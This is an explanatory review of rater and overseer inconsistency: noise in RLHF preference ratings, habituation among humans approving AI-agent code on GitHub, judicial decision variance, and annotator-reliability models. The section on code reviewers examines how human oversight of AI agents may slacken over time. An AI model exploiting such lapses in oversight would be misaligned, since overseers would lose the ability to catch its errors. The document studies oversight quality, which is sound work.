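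Some of the sentences may be ambiguous, but few people have moral views about them, so the result gives a rough idea of how much raters disagree when values aren't involved. With three workers per sentence instead of five, the workers would have disagreed on about 26% of the sentences. In the HateXplain dataset of online posts, three raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts. The comparison is loose, because HateXplain offered three labels, which made disagreement more likely. Even so, a good part of the disagreement about hateful posts might remain if all the raters had the same values.

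Inexperienced workers don't seem to have caused most of the noise. When the researchers left out people who had labelled only a few sentences, level noise fell but overall noise hardly changed. The format of the question had a clearer effect on level noise. In a separate test, six annotators from the researchers' own institutions answered questions on four topics, using both a four-point scale and a true-or-false format. Level noise was lower with true or false on three of the topics, even though the researchers had reduced the four points to two before comparing. On one of those topics, it was 0.05 instead of 0.16. Giving raters a longer scale may therefore not settle disagreements about hate speech.

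Noisy labels also affect how good a model appears. Kejriwal and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each group and scored it against two answer keys, the workers' majority and the dataset's official answers.

| Workers' votes | Accuracy against the majority | Accuracy against official answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 95% | 95% |
| Four to one | 90% | 86% |
| Three to two | 70% | 76% |

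Each row has only 100 sentences, so the differences between the two keys could easily be chance. The fall from the first row to the last is too large to be chance. Some of it may come from sentences that are hard for everyone, and some from three-to-two majorities being a poor guide to the right answer.

### A shift that many raters share

Unlike random slips, a shift that affects many raters in the same direction could change which answers a model learns to prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that psychological strain might cause such a shift. They hypothesize that people who work under sustained stress, often reading about abuse, self-harm or violence, come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and put off practical advice. The paper proposes an audit to test this but has no results yet.

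The reasoning starts from a simple equation:

recorded preference = ordinary preference + (share of ratings made under strain × shift under strain)

Suppose strain affects a fifth of the ratings and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If the share of ratings favoring that answer would otherwise have been 50%, it becomes 53%. Collecting more ratings from the same workforce would only make the 53% estimate more precise.

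Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives the comforting answer a reward advantage of 0.12. That is small for one pair of answers, but it could recur whenever a user is in distress, and training can magnify it. How much depends on the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With a penalty strength of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how strain affects preference data.

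Shared working conditions would also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research:

effective number of raters = number of raters / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 within each group reduces the effective sample size to about 48. This correlation makes the 53% estimate less certain, but the shift would remain even if the raters were independent.

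A shift of this kind would be bias, so a noise audit could miss it. Testing the reward model on new ratings from the same workforce wouldn't reveal it either.

Most evidence of strain comes from studying content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, often with little support. Much less is known about the people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct prediction is that raters prefer comforting answers more strongly the more disturbing material they have seen, but only companies with rater records can test this. Outsiders could check whether a model is unusually comforting about grief and loneliness but ordinary on factual questions, though the company might have made it that way on purpose.

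Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot that would give 200 prompts to three versions of the open model Tulu 3, taken from successive stages of its training. The pilot would test whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether strain affected anyone. The reactor requests in PluriHarms are evidence that something as minor as wording can shift the ratings of a whole group of raters. Distress could plausibly do the same, but that is still a guess.

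### How many raters an item needs

Developers commonly collect three to five ratings per item, which is often too few to reveal a minority opinion. If 20% of raters would call an answer harmful, a panel of three will include none of them 51% of the time, a panel of five 33%, and a panel of ten 11%.

On a fixed budget, using more raters per item means rating fewer items. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes how Google researchers studied this trade-off with simulations based on real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjective matters. In each simulation they compared two models, one made slightly worse than the other, and checked whether a statistical test could tell them apart. Adding items was generally better for measuring how often a model matched the majority, while adding raters, often to more than ten per item, was better for measuring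 how well it reproduced the range of opinion. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters per item.

This helps explain why earlier studies seem to conflict. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating n documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that spending the same budget on fewer items, with as many as 100 ratings each, can make results more reproducible. But the first study was about how to rank systems, and it compared only one rating per document with two.

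Most of these simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. In practice a harsh rater scores many items, and the harshness affects all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) kept track of who had rated what. For one measure of how well a model reproduced the range of opinion, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations in DICES, and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. These figures are approximate because the researchers tested only widely spaced numbers above ten. One rater per comment was still best for matching the majority on toxic comments, but the total number of ratings required rose from 500 to 2,500.

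These results are about telling two models apart and aren't general advice on collecting ratings. The DICES result used 1,000 ratings in total, so 100 raters per conversation left only ten conversations. Few developers would judge a chatbot's safety on ten conversations, even with many ratings of each. The simulated difference between the models was also large, because the researchers had altered 30% of one model's responses. When they altered 20%, the DICES comparison needed 2,500 ratings.

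### People who approve AI-written code

People who oversee AI agents are harder to study than raters because usually only one person reviews each action. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reports moderate agreement (kappa of 0.52) on the riskiness of 125 agent actions, but the three reviewers were language models role-playing as people.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines real decisions about code that AI agents submitted to open-source projects on GitHub, where a human reviewer can approve a submission, request changes or just comment. The study covers 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such submissions. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Individual approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

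| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human submissions and 30.7% of those from agents. By June, the rate for human submissions had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was about 10 points higher, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But this part of the study compares monthly averages, not how each reviewer treated the two kinds of code.

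Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation: people inspect code less carefully after approving a lot of it without trouble. Another possible explanation is that the code improved, since the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. If the code improved, people were right to approve more of it.

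The researchers favour habituation for several reasons. The submissions stayed about the same size, so the reviewers weren't simply getting easier work. Approval also rose more with the number of reviews a person had done than with the date. This second argument is better than the first, but a team that has worked with an agent for months may also have learned to give it clearer instructions, and the agent's submissions would then improve as the reviewers gained experience.

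The researchers rely most on the finding that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But reviewers comment when they find something to change, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The median time between submission and review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but nobody knows how much of that time the reviewers spent reading. Approval rose, but we can't tell from the records whether the reviewers became careless.

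If habituation is the cause, a noise audit could miss this shift too, because reviewers share it. An AI auditor trained on recent decisions might even flag the few reviewers who were still strict.

### Data that would settle the question

For raters, the most useful step would be to hide repeats in their ordinary work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a job of 10,000 ratings that costs $5,000, repeating 5% would add $250. If two or more people also rated the same items, a developer could compare two quantities:

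occasion noise² = half the average squared difference between one person's two scores for an item

system noise² = half the average squared difference between two people's scores for an item

For example, suppose the average squared difference is 400 between one person's repeated scores (a typical gap of 20 points) and 900 between two people's scores (a typical gap of 30 points). Squared occasion noise is then 200 and squared system noise is 450. About 44% of the variation comes from individuals scoring inconsistently, and 56% from lasting differences between people. The 44 PRISM cases can't provide this estimate because the researchers kept only cases with large gaps.

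The developer could test whether raters' stated reasons predict their scores on new items, to separate values from misunderstandings as causes of lasting inconsistency. Offering an "unsure" button on a random half of the items would help identify ratings that express no preference. If raters often press it for the items they score inconsistently, many of those scores probably expressed no preference.

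If raters' judgments all change in the same way, repeating comparisons or adding raters from the same workforce may not reveal it. To test for strain, a developer could instead give raters the same comparisons at random points in their shifts and record what each person had read beforehand. For code review, a company could plant known faults in some submissions, with its reviewers' general consent, and remove them before release. If reviewers catch fewer of these faults after a hundred reviews than after ten, they have become less careful. If they catch just as many, the rise in approvals probably reflects better code.

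## Measuring inconsistency when no two people judge the same case

Disagreement is easy to count when two people rate the same answer, but most oversight records contain only one person's decision on each case. An AI auditor working from these records has to determine whether outcomes differ because of the people deciding or because of the cases. Courts keep the same kind of records, and most attempts to solve this problem come from people who study judges.

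### What random assignment reveals

When a court assigns cases at random, as in the asylum study cited in *Noise*, a lasting gap between two judges' grant rates must come from the judges. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) worked out how much we can infer from such a gap about how often the judges would disagree on the same case.

Suppose Judge A grants 40% of asylum claims and Judge B grants 60%, and both decide the same 100 claims. They disagree least, on 20 claims, if B grants all 40 that A grants plus 20 others. They disagree most, on all 100, if B grants exactly the 60 that A refuses. If each granted claims at random at those rates, they would disagree on about 52. The court's records would look the same in all three situations.

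Every disagreement consists of one grant and one refusal, so two judges can't disagree more often than they grant or more often than they refuse. If A and B stand for their grant rates, this gives:

lowest possible disagreement = |A − B|

highest possible disagreement = the smaller of A + B and 2 − A − B

Votes on the US Supreme Court can be used to check these limits, because the justices decide the same cases. In the 2000 to 2009 terms, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. Those rates alone imply that they disagreed in between 33% and 91% of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41%. Disagreement equals the lower limit when two judges rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they set the cutoff, which is a form of level noise. It is higher when they rank the cases differently, as people with pattern noise do.

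Fischman applied the method to asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York in 2003. Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 claims, the most generous granted 89% and the strictest 2%. He calculated that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on at least 29% and at most 52% of claims. The upper figure adds almost no information, because 52% is the highest rate possible with 27 judges, reached if they split 14 to 13 on every claim. The lower figure means that a different judge would be expected to decide more than a quarter of the claims differently.

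An auditor can narrow the range by sorting cases into types. In an invented example, two overseers each approve half of an AI agent's actions, and half of the actions are file edits.

| | Overseer A approves | Overseer B approves | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits | 80% | 40% | 40–80% |
| Network requests | 20% | 60% | 40–80% |
| All actions, unsorted | 50% | 50% | 0–100% |

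The totals were identical despite disagreement on at least 40% of actions. A language model is well suited to sorting actions into types because it can read thousands of them. But finer types contain fewer actions each, so approval rates can differ by chance. If two identical overseers approve half of what they see and each handles only 50 actions, their approval rates will differ by about 8 percentage points on average.

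These comparisons fail if someone chooses who gets which case. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes an asylum study in which minors and other vulnerable claimants went disproportionately often to judges with low grant rates. A company may send the riskiest actions to its most experienced overseers, who would then look stricter than they are. Leaving out unfinished cases also biases the comparison. In New York, applicants abandoned or withdrew their claims more often when they drew a strict judge, so Fischman counted those claims as refusals instead of dropping them.

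Judges who decide in groups can also be inconsistent, even though they can correct one another. Swalve, in *Decision-Making on Collegial Courts*, studied more than 21,000 decisions on criminal appeals at the German Federal Court between 1990 and 2016. He estimates that about 18.5% would have come out differently before another panel. The panels differed most over assaults, appeals by the prosecution, and whether to reject an appeal or grant part of it. The estimate depends partly on Swalve's statistical model because, by Fischman's reasoning, records with one outcome per case can't yield a single figure without further assumptions. The chief judges are a likely source of the differences, since Swalve found that they had almost twice as much influence as their colleagues and pushed decisions in different directions.

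### How much of the disagreement must be error

People can use these records whether they consider inconsistency to be error or legitimate discretion, but the records limit what either side can claim. Suppose seven judges with the same mix of cases grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of them. If every case has one right outcome, the share that should be granted is the same for every judge, and each judge's error rate is at least the gap between his grant rate and that share. The average gap is smallest if the right share is the median rate, 30%. It is then 12.9 percentage points, so at least 12.9% of the decisions are wrong.

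If no judge is ever wrong, every case that the strictest and most lenient judges would decide differently must allow either outcome. At least 50 in every 100 cases are of this kind. Fischman shows that an observer can take any position between this assumption and the assumption that every case has a single correct answer, but the more cases the observer treats as having a single answer, the more errors he must accept that judges made.

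For the New York asylum claims, at least 20% of decisions were wrong if each claim had one right answer. If a fifth of the claims could properly have gone either way, at least 10% of decisions were still wrong. For no judge to have erred, the law must have allowed either decision in at least 84% of the claims, which few defenders of judicial discretion would accept. A developer could make the same calculation for raters who label randomly assigned answers as harmful or safe. It would show how much of their disagreement the developer can attribute to differing values before concluding that some labels are mistakes.

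The calculation gives only a minimum, because judges may share mistakes. If two judges were wrong in every case, adding a third who was always right would make their court less consistent but more accurate.

### Virtual judges

The limits from random assignment treat all cases of one type as alike. Another method uses the details of each case to predict what other judges would have done with it. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Equality before the Law* to study whether Chinese courts in different regions sentence alike. They write that the best test would be to have local judges decide the same cases independently. They consider this unrealistic, so they trained models to stand in for the judges.

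Researchers trained seven models, each on criminal cases from a different region, to predict the prison term from a description of the facts. Each model then predicted a sentence for every case in a separate test set, including cases from the other regions. If the models had learned their regions' sentencing habits, the spread of their predictions would show how differently the regions would treat the same defendant.

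As a simplified example, suppose three models predict sentences of 6, 9 and 12 months for the same theft. The standard deviation of the predictions is about 2.4 months. Sentences vary more for some crimes than for others, so Wang and colleagues divide by the standard deviation of the actual sentences. If that standard deviation is 8 months, the theft scores about 0.3. The Legal Inconsistency Coefficient is the average score over all test cases.

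To test the measure, the researchers created artificial groups of cases with identical facts and raised or lowered the sentences by known amounts. The coefficient's correlation with these differences was at least 0.94. However, it stayed above zero even when the sentences were identical, because models trained separately make different mistakes. The researchers also randomly divided the cases from a single region into seven groups, so regional differences couldn't explain any disagreement between the models.

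| Crime | Seven regions | One region, divided at random |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic offences | 0.553 | 0.127 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 |
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that region is an important cause of inconsistency. The table supports this well for traffic offences. For fraud, random groups scored about four fifths as high as regional groups, so most of the regional score may come from the models.

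The way a researcher builds the models can matter more than the judges. In a later experiment, the seven models shared a first stage, trained on all the regions, that turned the text into numbers. The score for theft fell from 0.376 to 0.056, although the courts' sentences were the same as before. The new models also predicted those sentences better, with an average error of 5.2 months instead of 6.7. Wang and colleagues present this as a way to remove regional bias from software that predicts sentences. For an auditor it is a warning, because much of the original score may have come from poorly trained models. (The shared stage may also have hidden some real differences, so the lower score isn't necessarily the right one.)

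Such scores can mislead when they are based on different numbers of models, because the standard deviation of two predictions tends to be smaller than that of seven. In the same study, the researchers trained one model on cases with male defendants and another on cases with female defendants, and found much lower scores than for the seven regions, such as 0.220 for theft. They infer that courts are far more consistent between genders than between regions. If the models in both experiments differed from one another equally, however, the score for gender would be about 64% of the score for regions. For theft it is 59%, so courts may be hardly any more consistent between genders than between regions.

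Zambrano applied the method to individual judges, using 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. A language model extracted facts from the rulings, such as each parent's request and any history of abuse. Zambrano trained separate models on the rulings of 13 judges and a general model on the pooled rulings of judges with fewer cases. With one type of algorithm, all 13 judge-specific models predicted their own judge's rulings better than the general model did. With each of two other types, 9 of the 13 did. The judge-specific models usually did worse on other judges' cases.

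The general model had 20 to 100 times as many rulings to learn from, so the judge-specific models must have learned something particular to each judge's cases. That probably included the judge's own habits, but a model trained on one judge's rulings also learns about the families who come to that court. A case can also involve several children, and if siblings were split between the training and test data, the judge-specific models would have had an unfair advantage.

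### Bail decisions in Harris County

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, looked more closely at the decisions their models failed to predict. They studied bail in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most people arrested there for misdemeanours go home soon after booking, but some appear before a magistrate, for example because they face a domestic violence charge or were already on release when arrested. The magistrate hears from the prosecutor and the public defender, then either grants a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, or sets a secured bond, which requires payment first. The study covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to January 2025, in which 21 magistrates granted personal bonds 17.5% of the time.

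Manchanda and colleagues built decision trees to predict each magistrate's rulings. Each tree bases its prediction on the answers to up to five yes-or-no questions about a case, such as whether the defendant is over 24. Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so choosing one would be arbitrary. The researchers therefore collected every tree that scored within 1% of the best. The number of these trees ranged from a handful for some magistrates to more than a thousand for others.

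About 18% of all decisions contradicted every good tree for the magistrate who made them, and this share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. The researchers removed these decisions and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. They conclude that magistrates mostly behave like simple algorithms, but removing the decisions that good trees get wrong is bound to make trees look more accurate. If a tree correctly predicts 78 of 100 decisions, for example, removing 18 of its 22 mistakes raises its accuracy to 78 of 82, or 95%.

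The magistrates seemed to rely on different facts, though the defendant's age was important for all 21 and the number of earlier warrants for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most important facts for 12 of them. That doesn't establish prejudice, since race may be correlated with something missing from the records, but the county can use it to choose which magistrates' decisions to examine.

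The study also lists rules meant to describe when particular magistrates disagree. Under one rule, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger, though the two magistrates never ruled on the same case. The researchers searched many possible rules for every pair of magistrates, so the most striking ones are probably partly due to chance. Such a rule is a good reason to ask the two magistrates how they treat young defendants, but it is weak evidence of how they would answer.

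### Decisions that no good tree explains

The unexplained 18% are the kind of decisions that an outlier-flagging system would send to a reviewer. Manchanda and colleagues picked 100 of them and read the court forms, including the magistrates' written reasons. They found one of three causes in every case.

Some forms contained errors. On one, the clerk or magistrate had ticked the boxes for both kinds of bond, and the database recorded a personal bond although the written comments were against it. Other decisions depended on records from outside the county. In one case, the magistrate knew that the defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, but the database didn't show this. The remaining decisions depended on details that had no field in the database. In two family assault cases of the same legal class, a defendant who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle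 received a personal bond, while one who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their baby did not.

If the same holds elsewhere, most of the decisions that an auditor flags as unusual will reflect gaps in its data. Such flags can still be useful. Someone should correct a form with both boxes ticked, and repeated flags on assault cases would show that the database needs a field for injury severity. But a manager who treated a high number of flags as carelessness might punish the people who notice the most. For example, an overseer of AI agents who regularly reads the files behind a proposed command would collect more flags than a colleague who reads only the command.

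The check doesn't prove that the 100 decisions were consistent, because the researchers examined only decisions that their trees got wrong. Someone who read 100 forms from decisions that the trees got right would probably also find details that no database holds in many of them. Reading both kinds of form without knowing which was which would show whether such details are more common in the decisions that the trees got wrong.

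A relevant detail also doesn't show that another magistrate would have made the same ruling. Colleagues might have released both defendants in the assault cases, or neither. And even if all 100 sampled decisions were sound, up to about 3% of the roughly 4,000 unexplained decisions, or about 120, could still be careless.

In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen suggests that unpredictable decisions may be the ones in which the facts don't push a judge strongly either way, leaving more room for irrelevant influences. He cites, for example, a finding that asylum judges are two percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they granted the previous one. A magistrate influenced in this way would still write down a reason, and a researcher who read the form later would count that reason as a detail missing from the data.

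### Why similar cases may not be similar

Manchanda and colleagues compared magistrates' bail decisions by matching each sampled case with two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by a different magistrate. They judged similarity from the recorded facts, giving the most weight to important ones such as the offence and the defendant's age. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike about 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for different magistrates. The researchers describe the second figure as close to random guessing and conclude that bail depends heavily on who the magistrate is.

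The 55% agreement between magistrates is harder to interpret. Two magistrates who each granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases, the overall rate, would agree 71% of the time, because both would usually set a secured bond. Actual agreement was below this chance level, perhaps because the matched cases contained many more personal bonds than the full records do. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either figure, since both come from the same sample.

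Missing facts could have widened that gap, because the researchers had already removed the unexplained decisions. Suppose two magistrates both grant a personal bond for family assault if the injury is minor and set a secured bond if it is serious, but the database records only "family assault". By chance, the first magistrate hears 55 minor cases and 45 serious ones, and the second hears 45 minor and 55 serious. The best tree for the first magistrate predicts a personal bond in every family assault case, and the best tree for the second always predicts a secured bond.

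Removing the decisions that these trees can't explain leaves the first magistrate with 55 personal bonds and the second with 55 secured bonds. In the remaining decisions, each magistrate appears perfectly consistent and the two appear never to agree, even though they would have made the same ruling in all 200 cases. Before the removal, similar cases would have had the same outcome about half of the time, whether the same magistrate or different magistrates decided them. The researchers could check for this problem by repeating the comparison with the unexplained decisions included.

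The magistrates also didn't hear quite the same kinds of case. Hearings in Harris County run day and night, and a magistrate who often works nights may see different arrests. Manchanda and colleagues trained a model to predict from the facts of a case which magistrate had heard it. The model scored 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for chance. They think these differences matter little, because the most important facts, such as age and warrants, were spread fairly evenly among the magistrates. But immigration holds and defendants' poverty were not, and if recorded facts differ between magistrates, unrecorded ones may differ too.

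The magistrates very probably differ, since judges who read identical case files in 1974 gave widely different sentences. But the bail records can't establish how much of the 21-point gap comes from the magistrates and how much from facts missing from the database.

### A test that separates missing facts from inconsistent people

The most direct test is to give other people the complete file. Suppose an auditor predicts that 10% of magistrates would grant a personal bond in a case, and the magistrate grants one. Ten colleagues receive everything she had, including a recording of the hearing, but not her ruling. If the auditor's prediction is right, about one of the ten will also grant the bond. If nine do, the file contains something important that the auditor's data lack. If five do, the missing facts matter, but the magistrates also disagree about how to interpret them.

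Another ten colleagues could decide from the recorded facts alone. If nine of those with the full file grant the bond but only one of these ten does, the missing facts must explain the difference. A single case could mislead, so the court would need to repeat this for perhaps a hundred flagged decisions, with some ordinary ones mixed in for comparison.

Courts would find this difficult. Zambrano reports that recruiting judges to decide identical files proved impractical, partly because judges take offence at the suggestion that they might differ. Fischman prefers sentencing councils, in which judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender and then discuss it. These judges have a practical reason to take part. Harris County already allows another judge to review a magistrate's bail decision on the next working day. If the county hid the original ruling from the reviewing judge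 in a random sample of cases, it would have much of the evidence it needs to measure inconsistency.

A company that oversees AI agents could run this test far more easily, because software can save exactly what the overseer saw. If its agents propose 10,000 actions a week, it could send a random 2% of them to a second overseer, who would see the same screen but not the first decision. If the two disagreed on 40 of the 200 actions, the company could estimate the true disagreement rate at roughly 14% to 26%. If it knew only that one overseer approved 40% of actions and the other 60%, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

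The saved screen won't include what an overseer knows from elsewhere, such as a colleague's warning that a server is about to fail. Both overseers should therefore write down their reasons before they learn of each other's decision. When they disagree, each should read the other's reasons and decide again. If one changes her mind on learning about the server, the saved screen lacked a fact that mattered to the decision. If both know about the server and still disagree, more data won't resolve the disagreement.

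## Scoring raters when the right answer is unknown

When several people label the same answers, software can estimate each person's reliability without an answer key by comparing their labels with a substitute, such as the other raters' labels, the person's own earlier labels or a language model's predictions. Raters whose labels differ from the substitute look unreliable, so the choice of substitute largely determines whether a method catches careless raters or penalizes those who disagree.

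### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The best-known method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often doctors made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. The doctors' error rates and the true answers could each be worked out from the other, so the algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate each doctor's error rate, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

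In an invented example, Dana, Eli and Fay label 20 chatbot answers as harmful or safe. They all agree on ten. On the other ten, Dana is outvoted twice, and Eli and Fay are outvoted four times each.

1. **Guess the true labels.** The first guess is the majority's label for each answer.
2. **Estimate each rater's error rate.** Compared with that guess, Dana is right 90% of the time, and Eli and Fay 80%.
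3. **Re-estimate the labels.** Take the two answers on which Dana stood alone. The chance that she is right and both others are wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.036. The chance that she is wrong and both others are right is proportional to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.064. Dana is therefore right with a probability of 0.036 / 0.1, or 36%.
4. **Repeat.** The algorithm returns to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, so Dana now gets 36% of a correct label for each of the two answers.

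| Round | Dana's accuracy | Eli's and Fay's accuracy | Chance that Dana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 52% |
| Final | 95% | 72% | 72% |

In the end, the algorithm overrules the majority on both answers. Eli and Fay each agree with Dana on 14 of the 20 answers but with each other on only 12. If their mistakes are independent, the likeliest explanation is that Dana is usually right. (To keep the sums short, the example gives each rater one error rate and assumes that harmful and safe answers are equally common. The full algorithm estimates how common each label is, and a separate error rate for each.)

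Separate error rates let the algorithm learn from poor raters too. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that someone who picks one label 90% of the time, whatever the item, adds no information, so the algorithm ignores her labels. Someone who always gives the wrong label is as useful as someone who is always right, because the algorithm can reverse his answers. But if too many raters are wrong in this way, the algorithm can't determine which group is right.

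### How a correct minority loses

Suppose five people label 100 answers and agree on 80 of them, calling 40 harmful and 40 safe. The other 20 are jokes about disabled people. Two of the raters use wheelchairs and call all 20 jokes harmful, while the other three call them all safe. The first guess at each right answer is the majority's label, so the two appear to have wrongly flagged 20 of 60 safe answers, an error rate of 33%. The other three appear to have made no mistakes, and repeating the steps doesn't change these results.

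The labels would look the same if the two were right and the other three had missed 20 of 60 harmful answers. The algorithm assigns this a lower probability because three people would have to be wrong instead of two. It can't represent the two groups applying different standards. Dana's labels could prevail over the majority's because the people who outvoted her often disagreed with each other, but these three never disagree.

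Zhao's lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the algorithm: raters' errors are independent once we know the true label, their error rates stay constant, and all items are equally hard. Raters who share a training session or a point of view violate the first, and code reviewers who become more lenient over time violate the second.

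The problem also appears in real safety ratings. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid–Skene to the DICES ratings of chatbot safety and found that it treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The paper concedes that anyone who believes each conversation has one true label could object that the comparison penalises the algorithm for estimating that label, which is what it is designed to do.

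One remedy, used in *NUTMEG*, is to allow a separate true label for each group of raters. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested it on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority that held a different view on some items. As the share of such items grew, Dawid–Skene and four other methods recovered the minority's view less often, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG's estimates of each rater's competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a relative of Dawid–Skene.

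However, the simulated raters followed NUTMEG's assumption that everyone in a group who tries will give the same label, and real groups are less uniform. On real ratings, NUTMEG helped models predict what people find polite but made no significant difference to predictions of what they find offensive. Small groups also need many labels. In the simulations, a minority of 30% needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, and a minority of 10% would have needed more than 15.

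### Separating a harsh rater from a poor answer

For scores on a scale, psychologists who study exams have models that separate the examiner's severity from the difficulty of the question. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied one of these, the many-facet Rasch model, to OpenAI's data on summaries of news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The model predicts how likely a rater is to choose a score of k instead of the score just below it:

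log(chance of k / chance of k − 1) = quality of the summary − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

The threshold reflects how reluctant that rater is to move up to that score. Suppose the right-hand side equals 1 for a typical rater choosing between a 4 and a 5. She picks the 5 about 73% of the time. A rater whose severity is 1 unit higher picks it 50% of the time. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores, as long as the raters' work overlaps. If one team scores only summaries that nobody else sees, there is no way to tell from the scores whether the team is harsh or its summaries are bad.

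Most raters had a severity near zero, but a few were consistently harsh or lenient. Rater 10 was harsh and also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, a model called T5 produced the best AI summaries. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that lenient raters had made some systems look better than they were. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the data. They say most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a lenient rater should have raised every system's score. They also fitted a separate model to each system because a single model for all of them couldn't be estimated, so the adjusted scores may not be on exactly the same scale. They present the analysis as a proof of concept.

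The adjustment keeps a harsh rater's ranking of answers but discards her standard for how good an answer must be. This suits comparisons between systems but is less suitable when the standard itself is in dispute, as it was among the psychiatrists who scored boundaries. The model would probably treat the strictest psychiatrist's low scores as severity and correct for them. It also has no term for a rater who is strict only about certain topics.

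*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds item difficulty to the Dawid–Skene model, so that a mistake on a hard item counts less against the rater. But the model still infers one consensus label per item, so a rater who dissents can be counted as wrong.

### Comparing raters with themselves

Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024), in *ARTICLE*, tested whether each rater's labels were consistent with one another, without requiring the rater to agree with anyone else. They gave a small language model, Mistral-7B, ten comments that one person had labelled as offensive or not, and had it predict that person's other labels. They scored the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model finds the offensive labels without raising false alarms. If F1 was below 0.45, they judged the rater inconsistent and removed all of that person's labels. One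 such rater had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and an obscene remark as inoffensive.

ARTICLE was tested on 20,000 comments from the toxicity dataset used for jury learning and on VOICED, a set of 2,338 YouTube comments. After ARTICLE removed the inconsistent raters, the same model predicted what Democrats, Republicans and Independents each found offensive as a group. The comparison method, CrowdTruth, filters raters by their agreement with others. On the toxicity data, F1 was about 0.03 higher with ARTICLE than with CrowdTruth. On VOICED, it was between 0.56 and 0.62 with ARTICLE and about 0.45 with CrowdTruth.

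The remaining labels are easier to predict in these tests, as expected after removing the people who were hard to predict, but this doesn't show that those people were careless. ARTICLE removed about 30% of raters from the toxicity data and 45% from VOICED, and it would be surprising if so many were careless. Most people in the toxicity data had labelled only about 20 comments, which leaves ten for the test, so one or two wrong predictions could decide whether a rater stayed.

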